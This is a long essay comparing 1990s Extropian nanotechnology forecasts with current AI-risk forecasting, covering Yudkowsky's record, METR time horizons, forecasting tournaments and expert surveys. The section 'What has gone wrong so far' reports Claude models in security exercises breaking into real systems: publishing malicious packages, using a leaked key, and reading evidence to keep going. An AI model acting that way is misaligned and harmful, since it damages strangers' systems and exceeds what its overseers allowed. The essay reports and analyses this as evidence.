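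Since then, AI has advanced through enormous amounts of data and computing power, which fits Hanson's account better. But Hanson had also praised Cyc, a project to build AI by entering common-sense facts by hand, which proved a dead end. Yudkowsky's defenders rightly add that the programs behind today's models are short and general, as he might have hoped. Still, a basement was a poor guess for where AI would be built, and it would have led a forecaster to look for danger in the wrong place.

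Garfinkel's other examples depend more on his own judgement. He thought Yudkowsky's early arguments had too many gaps to justify the roughly 50 per cent chance of doom that Yudkowsky remembered giving around the early 2010s. He also criticised the use of theorems showing that anyone with consistent preferences acts as if maximising some quantity. Drexler and others had objected that such theorems reveal little about how future AI systems will behave. Finally, Garfinkel complained that Yudkowsky never seemed to account for these mistakes when making new forecasts.

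Garfinkel called his own examples "cherry-picked" and wrote that a fuller survey would surely give a better impression. He thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that he would later want to correct something. In a follow-up he conceded that he should have explained how he chose the examples, which were mostly the first that came to mind. He also conceded that he had not properly defended his conclusion about deference, and said he might drop the example about the theorems. He still thought the record showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

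### Replies to Garfinkel

Yudkowsky tells readers on his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. This disclaimer doesn't cover his later debate with Hanson. One defender compared the nanotechnology forecast to a foolish high-school essay, and noted that the 2001 schedule came with the caveat that it was "only a guess" and depended on funding. Another commenter replied that people can disown an opinion but can't remove a failed prediction from their record.

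It matters whether Yudkowsky learned from the failure. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he describes looking back in late 2002 at his 1997 AI plans and seeing how dangerous they were. According to Garfinkel, writings like this explain why Yudkowsky took so long to fear AI, but they don't examine why he had been so sure about nanotechnology. Yudkowsky has also mocked his younger self, "a certain teenaged futurist," for forecasts made in 1999, and explained that almost nobody then attached probabilities to such dates. But he considers it invalid to argue from his youthful mistakes that other people can't do better. He is right that one man's errors at twenty don't limit what others can forecast, but they are still relevant to his own later forecasts, especially one that so closely resembles the old one.

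Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a different defence in the discussion below the essay. He argued that people who break new ground will make mistakes, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He said researchers with cleaner records had mostly avoided big claims, often because they had not had the early insights. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought pioneers are valuable mainly for showing which ideas to take seriously, and much less for the exact probabilities they give.

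Ngo illustrated this with a grant to support Yudkowsky's work. Suppose the grant's value depends on a few claims that Yudkowsky thinks 90 per cent likely and everyone else thinks 10 per cent likely. A funder who halves Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence and gives the result 30 per cent of the weight arrives at 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 20 per cent. Ignoring Yudkowsky would give 10 per cent. Ngo thought a factor of two would rarely change a decision in such an uncertain field.

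Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered that the factor could be in the thousands. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at 99.99 per cent. If so, work to prevent extinction by a pandemic would matter in only one future out of ten thousand by Yudkowsky's estimate, but in more than half for someone who put the chance below 50 per cent, so the two estimates imply very different budgets.

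Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was an unusually original thinker but denied that this made his probabilities more reliable. He later wrote that the first person to take an unpopular theory seriously may have been early because they were overconfident. Future Matters, a newsletter about the long-term future, broadly agreed with his conclusions but found some of the objections to his method plausible.

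Ngo's defence works well for deciding what to read, but less well for deciding how worried to be, because that depends on the probability of catastrophe. Garfinkel's evidence is good reason to discount Yudkowsky's near-certainty, but it does not bring the estimate close to zero, and Garfinkel did not think it did. He put the probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits of per cent, which he called "extremely high".

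### One premise and many forecasts

Yudkowsky kept nanotechnology in his thinking after his first forecast failed, but by the debate with Hanson he saw it as something an AI would invent. The 1990s futurists often bundled their beliefs this way, so that accepting one forecast made the others seem natural.

Some of these bundled beliefs rested on a general premise about progress. Bostrom's *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997) began from the observation that technology seemed to be growing exponentially, with scientific knowledge doubling every 10 to 20 years. Anyone who believes that all technology is accelerating will expect molecular assemblers, longer lives and thinking machines early, without studying the obstacles to each. If the premise overstates the pace of progress, all of these forecasts will be too early, so a missed nanotechnology forecast is also evidence against the AI forecast.

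Other Extropians linked the technologies in a particular order. In *Controlling AI* (1996), Peter Voss expected nanotechnology without AI to be "quite limited", but thought AI would be able to develop nanotechnology. Nobody had superhuman AI in the years when assemblers failed to appear, so Voss would have predicted their absence, and it barely counts against him. In 1999, Yudkowsky feared that nanotechnology would come first, so its absence counts heavily against him. How much the failure counts against each member of the list therefore depends on how he linked the forecasts.

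People who met on the list already shared the general premise, so their agreement was partly a result of who had joined. Garfinkel worried about "deference cascades" around AI, in which one person adopts a high estimate out of respect for Yudkowsky and others then adopt it from that person. Ten people can seem to have confirmed a forecast that only one of them examined, and if it is wrong, their errors are correlated.

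Cal Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* describes a recent exchange in which the journalist Ezra Klein asked Yudkowsky about critics who thought AI was stalling. Yudkowsky replied that he had needed to tell "these Johnny-come-lately kids to get off my lawn". Newport, one of those critics, concluded that people should not mistake conviction for correctness. That is good advice, and long membership of a movement doesn't make someone right either. But AI did not stall, so Yudkowsky was right on this point and his newer critics were wrong.

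Today's camps bundle beliefs too. People in Yudkowsky's school tend to expect AI to arrive suddenly, as one dominant system, with catastrophic results. Researchers who expect it to arrive gradually also tend to expect many competing systems and a better chance of survival. These beliefs partly support one another, since a sudden jump leaves less time to correct mistakes. But someone who adopts all of them on joining a camp has not examined each one.

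The optimists' bundle of beliefs looks more like the old one. Giulio Prisco, who spoke with More on the Turing Church podcast, extends his new-found optimism to "all Extropian technologies". He may be right if AI can remove the obstacles in every field. Given the 1990s record, sceptics should ask anyone who expects AI to cure ageing soon how it will shorten clinical trials.

The case for worrying about AI depends on fewer of the bundled beliefs. The disaster scenarios Bostrom described in 1996 involved a virus and a quarrel between great powers, and neither required a molecular assembler. Some researchers also accept parts of Yudkowsky's argument and reject the rest. Future Matters reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees with him that catastrophically risky AI could come soon and without warning, but thinks he is overconfident and misunderstands how research makes progress.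 When researchers accept some of these claims and reject others, their views are harder to dismiss as a package inherited from the Extropians.

### The debate of January 2026

In January 2026 four veterans of the Extropians list debated the future of AI online: More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and the transhumanist Natasha Vita-More. Voss introduced them. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), by a writer who counts himself in the "hardline pro-AI camp", describes the debate as a revival in which the same people discussed the same issues as in the late 1990s.

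Yudkowsky argued that nobody understands how today's language models work, and that a superintelligence built in the same way would drive humanity extinct. It could kill people without hating them, simply to use their atoms for something else. The usual illustration is a machine that turns everything into paperclips, an example both Yudkowsky and Sandberg thought they might have invented. Yudkowsky wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules. He would call it a success if humanity survived, even if that took a conventional war.

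More answered that everyone alive is already dying of old age, and that advanced AI could help prevent this. Yudkowsky's opponents generally treated failing to build AI as an existential risk in its own right. They preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards to the perfect safety he demanded, and proposed a "technological immune system" of vaccines and defensive software. Vita-More told the others that they had known each other for decades and were not aligned.

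The debate can't show how opinion divides among former Extropians, because four people who agreed to take part are not a representative sample and the organisers had every reason to invite someone who would disagree. It does show that people can share forums and vocabulary for thirty years and still reach opposite conclusions about whether to build superhuman AI. Yudkowsky's opponents are also the ones who still make the movement's central promise, that technology will defeat ageing. A sceptic who discounts Yudkowsky because of the people he associated with in the 1990s has at least as much reason to discount the accelerationists who repeat that promise, because the movement's record on extending life is among its worst.

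More himself is still hopeful about the technology, but he has become less confident about dates and expects slower progress, which is a reasonable response to the record of the movement he founded. In the conversation with Prisco, he doubted that language models, or the transformer design they use, would lead to superintelligence or solve problems like ageing in the near future. He expected regulation and culture to slow the spread of new technology, which often follows an S-shaped curve instead of an ever steeper one. He also recommended arranging to be frozen after death, because medical breakthroughs might not come in time for his generation. In 2025, his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, carried essays titled "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" and "The Non-Singular Singularity".

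### People who worry about AI without any link to the Extropians

The fear of intelligent machines is much older than the Extropians. A timeline by Muehlhauser (2012), who was then running Yudkowsky's institute, starts with the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863. It also includes a mid-1960s warning that machine intelligence could lead to utopia or "the extermination of the human race", along with the view that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people. Vinge, in *Technological Singularity*, recalled that awareness of the coming upheaval spread from the 1960s through the 1980s, perhaps first among science-fiction writers. The Extropians revived an existing worry and argued about it in unusual detail. The worry may still be mistaken, but it does not depend on the judgement of one mailing list's members.

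For a long time, though, few AI researchers took it up. *The Scouts*, a podcast episode about a 2015 conference organised by the physicist Max Tegmark, describes a "completely dysfunctional" conversation. Outsiders such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom were raising concerns, while people in the field either had not thought about them or felt threatened. Tegmark wanted to get both sides into one room.

Insiders have joined since. Scott Aaronson, a leading theorist of computation, had doubted that there was useful work to do on AI safety. In 2022 he took a year's leave to work on it at OpenAI, and compared his change of mind to Yudkowsky's. Coxon and the signatories of the July 2026 letter also worked on the systems that concern them, which gave them access to evidence that nobody on a mailing list in 1996 could have had.

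The number of worried people with no link to the 1990s groups depends on what counts as a link. Very few of today's AI researchers can have posted to the Extropians list or attended a Foresight conference, if only because many were children at the time. But if reading Bostrom or talking with someone who has read Yudkowsky counts, almost everyone in the field has a link, including people who think both men are wrong. A link of this looser kind shows where someone heard an idea, but a person may hear of a danger from an unreliable source and then check it properly.

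A better test is whether someone would still be worried if Yudkowsky and Bostrom had never written about AI. Nobody can run that experiment, so the closest substitute is to ask people for their reasons. Someone who cites Yudkowsky's confidence adds no independent evidence, whatever their job title. An engineer who describes how a model behaved in a test offers evidence that others can check, even if the engineer first heard about AI risk from a former Extropian.

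## What could be observed about nanotechnology then and about AI now

In 1995, people could check the case for molecular nanotechnology by studying Drexler's calculations, looking at images of atoms that physicists had moved one at a time, or extending a trend line on a graph, but no assembler existed to test. In 2026, a person who doubts what companies claim for AI can give a model a task and grade the result. Such tests help a lot in judging what machines can do and when, but much less in judging the risk of catastrophe.

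### What the nanotechnologists had to go on

Drexler's main technical work, the 1992 book *Nanosystems*, set out designs for gears, bearings and other parts made of diamond-like material. He calculated how stiff they would be and how much heat they would give off. Such calculations can show that a part would hold together once it was made, but they are much less useful for working out how to make the first one without a machine that can already place atoms.

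He also pointed to ribosomes, which build proteins in living cells by following genetic instructions. They prove that molecular machines can exist, but they work in water and make only one family of molecules. Assemblers were supposed to make almost anything, and chemists disputed whether anyone could get from ribosomes to assemblers.

In the most striking experiment, the IBM physicist Don Eigler spelled the company's initials with 35 xenon atoms in 1989. He used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which has a tip fine enough to push single atoms. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, and the atoms stayed in place only because the surface was a few degrees above absolute zero. Ten years later, physicists at Cornell used the same kind of microscope to bond carbon monoxide molecules to individual iron atoms, which was closer to construction. These experiments showed that single atoms could be handled,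 but they were still a very long way from a machine that could build a copy of itself.

Advocates also extrapolated from computer chips, whose components had been shrinking steadily for decades and, if that continued, would approach the size of atoms early in the next century. Chipmakers kept the trend going for a long time, which is how a terabyte came to fit on a device the size of a fingernail. But the trend measured how finely manufacturers could print patterns on silicon, and an assembler would not work by printing. Even a correct forecast of the trend would not have shown when a machine could build a gear from single atoms.

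The nanotechnologists did not have even a crude assembler, so sceptics and believers could argue only about whether one was possible. If a crude one had existed in 1990, and a slightly better one in 1993, they could have argued about the rate of improvement.

### Time horizons

Crude versions of AI have existed for years. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks their improvement by the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays skilled people to do each task, usually in programming, machine learning or cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to show how each model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. For a model with horizon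 *h* and a task that takes a person time *t*, the predicted chance of success is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where β controls how steeply the chance falls.

People often misread the measure. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and models usually finish several times faster. It also doesn't mean the model can do half of what a professional does in two hours, because the people METR timed were new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day, and someone who already knew the code would have been quicker. Success can also vary among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

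METR introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. At the old seven-month pace, the horizon would have grown to only about seven hours by then. METR changed the tasks in between, so results from the two sets are not strictly comparable. By May 2026, the best models were succeeding at so many of the old tasks that METR had stopped trusting any measurement above 16 hours.

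The rate of improvement is more certain than any single time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis without treating the human times as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR happened to time more skilled people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

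Mathematics offers a check on AI capabilities that does not depend on METR's choice of tasks, and people can verify a proof without a theory of intelligence. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems have since proved theorems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to prove.

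### Benchmarks and ordinary work

The best objection to these figures is that METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, because they have clear instructions and a computer can usually mark them. When METR tried messier work for its November update, the results were less impressive. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

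In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap by comparing horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their internal use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as the one Google observed.

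A factor of 33 is about five doublings on an exponential trend, so if real work were improving at METR's pace of 3.6 months per doubling, it would reach any given level about a year and a half after the benchmarks did. Naam's more damaging finding is that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. If that continues, the delay will lengthen and nobody will be able to use METR's chart to predict when human-level AI will arrive. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to show whether the slower growth will continue.

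Naam's dispute with the forecasters is very different from the old dispute about assemblers. He calls AI's capabilities impressive and argues about how much a benchmark overstates them, and both sides can check those capabilities again in a few months.

The measurements are therefore strong evidence about feasibility and timing, two of the four claims that a technological forecast can contain. Machines already do a great deal of demanding intellectual work, so a sceptic about feasibility has to argue that the methods that succeeded elsewhere will fail on some remaining part, such as choosing what to research. This position is reasonable but much narrower than doubting the whole project. The measurements also rule out the view that human-level AI is as remote as it looked in 1995, though people can still reasonably disagree about its timing by years or even decades. They provide much less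 evidence about how far AI will change the world, and hardly any about whether people will survive it.

### Why capable systems may change the world slowly

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept most of what the measurements show. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and regard advanced AI as transformative, but they think how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than model quality will. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still has to go through years of clinical trials, partly because of regulation and partly because untested drugs can hurt people. Kapoor et al. want researchers to ask which of these delays could be shortened, instead of assuming that a superintelligence will remove them or that they will never change.

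They also doubt that progress on checkable tasks will carry over to other tasks. They see a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of work, and in their own first test, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers AI agents wrote. Many forecasts of very fast progress depend on AI taking over AI research. If AI can run experiments but can't tell which are worth running, that step will take longer than one would expect from the charts.

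The 1990s record gives some support to their argument about institutions, since digital cash worked but nearly everyone kept using government money. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier statement of the position by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, objected to treating AI as something like a separate species, the reference class in which Freitas-Groff found the most alarming figures.

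The argument is weaker on harm that needs nobody's approval. A regulator can delay a drug for ten years, and a hospital can decline to buy a diagnostic system, but neither has any say over an AI that gets into a computer network without permission. Kapoor and colleagues answer that societies should make themselves more resilient, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. That is sensible advice, but in giving it they concede that slow adoption is not enough protection by itself.

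### What has gone wrong so far

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises that the same outside partner had built. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target and was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

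The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. The model needed an email address to open an account on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. It looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number so that it could register an address. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. It then published three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one leaked a password or key that the model used to enter a real security company's database.

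Throughout this, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was inside a simulation. In July Anthropic had largely taken such statements at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It then reran the model from various points in the record, editing the evidence the model saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic had seen no signs of misconduct this serious in its tests before release.

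Anthropic also reported more reassuring findings. The models did not coordinate with one another, hide what they had done or pursue any goal beyond the exercise. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as bad. In a simulated replay, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. These findings call for caution because Anthropic is assessing its own product, though it has given METR wide access for an independent investigation.

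These incidents are good evidence for one step in the argument for AI catastrophe, that capable systems can act against people's interests even when nobody told them to. They also fit the danger Yudkowsky describes, in which a machine does harm without malice because it is pursuing some other goal. A model whose only goal was to finish an exercise recklessly damaged strangers' systems in the process. Nobody in the 1990s had comparable evidence for gray goo, since no self-copying machine had ever run even slightly out of control.

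These incidents are not evidence that AI will cause human extinction. To do that, a system would have to do vastly more harm, and persist and succeed despite people's attempts to stop it. The models in these incidents had no aim beyond the exercise, and one stopped its attack unprompted when it realised that the systems were real, though in most of Anthropic's reruns it carried on. Similar incidents would be likely whether engineers were gradually training the fault away or it was getting worse with each more capable model. The fall from 80 to 30 per cent is some evidence that the fault is being trained away, but it is hard to know how much, because the newer models acted harmfully only after writing, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.

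### The forecasting tournament of 2022

If today's progress was foreseeable, the people who foresaw it may deserve more trust about what comes next. The largest attempt to test this, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT made AI an everyday topic. It brought together specialists in threats to humanity and superforecasters with proven records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes them as two groups with different claims to know about humanity's future.

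The 169 participants answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some due within a few years and others at the end of the century. They first made forecasts alone, then in separate teams of specialists and superforecasters, and finally in mixed teams where the two groups had to argue with each other. The organisers paid for accuracy and persuasive explanations to see whether people who disagreed about extinction would come closer to agreeing.

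After months of argument with each other, AI experts and superforecasters had hardly converged on the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The experts' median was 3 per cent, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent. These figures exclude a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports what participants had predicted about four AI results that later occurred. Three were results on standard language model tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and understanding of long texts (QuALITY). The fourth was the Olympiad gold.

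| What happened | Probability given by superforecasters | Probability given by domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off in all four cases. The same advances in language models lay behind all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones. The nanotechnologists were embarrassed by surprises in the opposite direction, when progress was slower than they expected.

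The participants made the familiar mistake of expecting too much progress on other technologies. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on both questions. They expected more change in their own fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. Albright's panel had found much the same difference between computing and other fields in the forecasts of 1967.

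Across all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual members of both groups did no better than assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than extending the trend. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, for which these simple methods work well.

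### Forecasters who expected more

Since the tournament, people closer to AI have also tended to guess too low. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that if a company leader promised something in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to eighteen. He included his own forecasts from March 2025, which were too low.

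Ajeya Cotra, whose simplified 2020 model Landau-Taylor had criticised, now works at METR. In January 2026 she guessed that the best time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. By March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative. If the new tasks are comparable with the old, METR's November figure of 27 hours makes her first guess look rather good, and suggests that people can overcorrect within a few weeks when a trend is moving fast.

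*AI 2027* is the most detailed of the recent forecasts. Kokotajlo and several colleagues published it in April 2025. In their scenario, AI companies automate programming and then AI research, which leads to superintelligence during 2027. In one version AI kills humanity, and in another people slow development and keep control. Unlike Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo and his colleagues gave dates and numbers that anyone could check.

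In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and that most of the other predictions were on schedule. At 65 per cent, the jump from automated programming to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and the middle of 2029. In July they raised the 65 per cent estimate to about 75 per cent. Kurzweil's example is a warning about forecasters who grade their own work, but Lifland and Kokotajlo did at least find that progress was slower than they had predicted.

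Their expected dates have moved both later and earlier. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder, an AI that a company would keep over all its human programmers, was late 2029. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved it up to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, mostly because time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect an AI researcher better than the best human teams to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress.

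The November change rests on weaker public evidence than the earlier one. It followed METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), with AI responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it was open to several readings. Outsiders can't check this estimate the way they can repeat an experiment on a public model, so a forecast that moves by a year or more because of it deserves less confidence than one that moves because of a published trend.

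Critics have also attacked the model behind the dates, and its makers accept some of the criticism. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether each doubling will come faster than the one before, which makes an enormous difference to the forecast. If the next doubling and every later one take four months, the horizon grows for ever without becoming infinite. If the next takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 4/(1 − 0.9), or 40 months; at 5 per cent less, it takes 80 months. A few years of noisy data can barely distinguish these cases. Kurzweil's forecasts about chips went wrong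 because he made the same kind of assumption, that the rate of growth would itself keep rising.

Naam's comparison counts more against the scenario than against METR. He calculates that, at 80 per cent success, *AI 2027* implied horizons more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google report from their own work. Lifland and his colleagues now prefer to forecast from how much AI speeds up programmers inside the companies, which should be closer to real work. It will be fairly clear by the end of 2027 who was more accurate.

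### Being right about progress and being right about extinction

The tournament's organisers compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their beliefs about long-term risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. Readers therefore can't use the participants' short-run record on AI progress to decide whom to believe about the danger.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem. Only some of the 38 questions were about AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute found overall parity between experts and superforecasters, so there was little difference in skill that the risk estimates could have correlated with. Someone who underestimated AI in 2022 also has a reason to revise now. The Olympiad result should have raised a superforecaster's 0.38 per cent if that estimate depended partly on the belief that powerful AI was far off, but should have barely changed it if it depended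 on the belief that people would keep control of such machines whenever they came.

Conversely, if a superhuman AI researcher appears next year, *AI 2027* will have earned a good deal of trust about timing. But a correct date would not confirm the further assumptions behind the ending in which AI kills everyone, about what goals such systems would have and whether people would notice in time. Even the AI questions in the tournament's next round, due in 2030, are mostly about capability and its economic effects. One asks whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1 per cent and the experts at 9 per cent.

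## Experts, institutions and governments then and now

By the end of 2003, nanotechnology had mainstream support, including a presidential initiative, an act of Congress worth billions of dollars, and a Nobel laureate among its leading champions. This weakens a common objection to the comparison with the Extropians, which is that Nobel laureates, company heads and government institutes now worry about AI. The comparison depends on which claims about the technology these people and institutions accepted.

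### Governments funded a different nanotechnology

In June 1992 Drexler testified about molecular nanotechnology to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Al Gore. In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative and proposed raising federal spending on the field by 84 per cent, to about $495 million a year. He spoke of materials ten times as strong as steel and of finding tumours only a few cells in size.

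The initiative defined nanotechnology as work on matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, a definition that covered catalysts, coatings, chip components and drug particles. Very little of the money went towards assemblers. In 2001, the Foresight Institute acknowledged in a set of discussion exercises for its supporters that most nanotechnology research was not directed towards molecular manufacturing, and that there was a "persistent disconnect, even in the technical community" over whether such manufacturing was feasible. It thought that "nothing less than an existence proof" would settle the matter. It asked "What are we missing?" as well as whether the underlying problem was technological illiteracy or narrow-mindedness.

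The best-known warning came from outside chemistry, in Bill Joy's April 2000 *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics more than nuclear weapons, because their products might copy themselves and small groups might be able to make them. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous lines of research. Joy was an eminent engineer, but he relied heavily on Drexler, Kurzweil and Moravec. His essay brought gray goo to a much larger audience but added no evidence that an assembler could exist.

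Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel prize in chemistry for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, helped persuade Congress to fund nanotechnology, but he thought the assembler was impossible. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that a machine building with single atoms would need many tiny "fingers" to control a reaction. Because the fingers would be made of atoms themselves, he wrote, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of what they held.

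*Chemical & Engineering News* published an exchange of letters between Drexler and Smalley on 1 December 2003. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed the molecular fingers Smalley had criticized, and that enzymes and ribosomes already build molecules without them. Smalley answered that enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water can't produce steel or silicon chips. He accused Drexler's circle of having "scared our children". Drexler's complaint about the fingers was fair, but he could not say in any detail which reactions would replace them, and few prominent chemists took his side.

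Two days later President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. Drexler's concerns influenced the act. Congress ordered a study of responsible development that was to consider self-replicating machines and the use of nanotechnology in developing artificial intelligence. An earlier House version had called for a study of whether "molecular manufacturing" was feasible, but the final act replaced this with "molecular self-assembly", which chemists were already doing.

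Two scientific reviews followed. In Britain, after newspapers reported that the Prince of Wales was worried about gray goo, the government commissioned a study from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. Their working group reported in July 2004 that it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that self-copying nanoscale machines were possible. It was much more concerned about loose nanoparticles and nanotubes, which might be toxic, and recommended that regulators treat them as new chemicals.

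The US National Research Council was less dismissive in its 2006 review, *A Matter of Size*. Its committee accepted that people could make theoretical calculations about manufacturing systems like Drexler's, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems would eventually be, or which research would lead to them. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. The committee left open whether assemblers were feasible, but it did not support predictions that they would arrive soon.

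The United States has since spent more than $40 billion through the initiative. This spending shows that governments took nanoscale science seriously, but it did not reflect confidence in Drexler's forecasts.

### What AI researchers answer when asked

Pollsters have asked AI specialists directly about catastrophe. The most frequently cited survey is one that Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. Her team wrote to researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals. Of the 18,459 with working addresses, 2,778 answered at least one question, which AI Impacts counts as a response rate of 15 per cent.

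In one version of the main question, respondents estimated how likely it was that future progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to what "AI catastrophe" means here. The 1,321 people who received that version gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, and some very high ones raised the mean. Other respondents received a version limited to the next hundred years or one about losing control of AI. The median for each of the three versions was 5 or 10 per cent.

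Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the survey question and drew attention to the researchers' links with effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A respondent who has never thought about extinction may write down 5 per cent only because the form requires a number and zero seems rash.

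Worried people may also have been more likely to reply. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, answers that the invitation did not reveal the topic, that respondents were paid, and that 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it. Self-selection can affect results. At a public event about AI risk at Harvard, where everyone had chosen to attend, the median answer to a similar question was around 50 per cent.

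This could have distorted Grace's result substantially. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent of her respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. If such people were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up between about 23 and 34 per cent of all the researchers she contacted, which is still a large minority.

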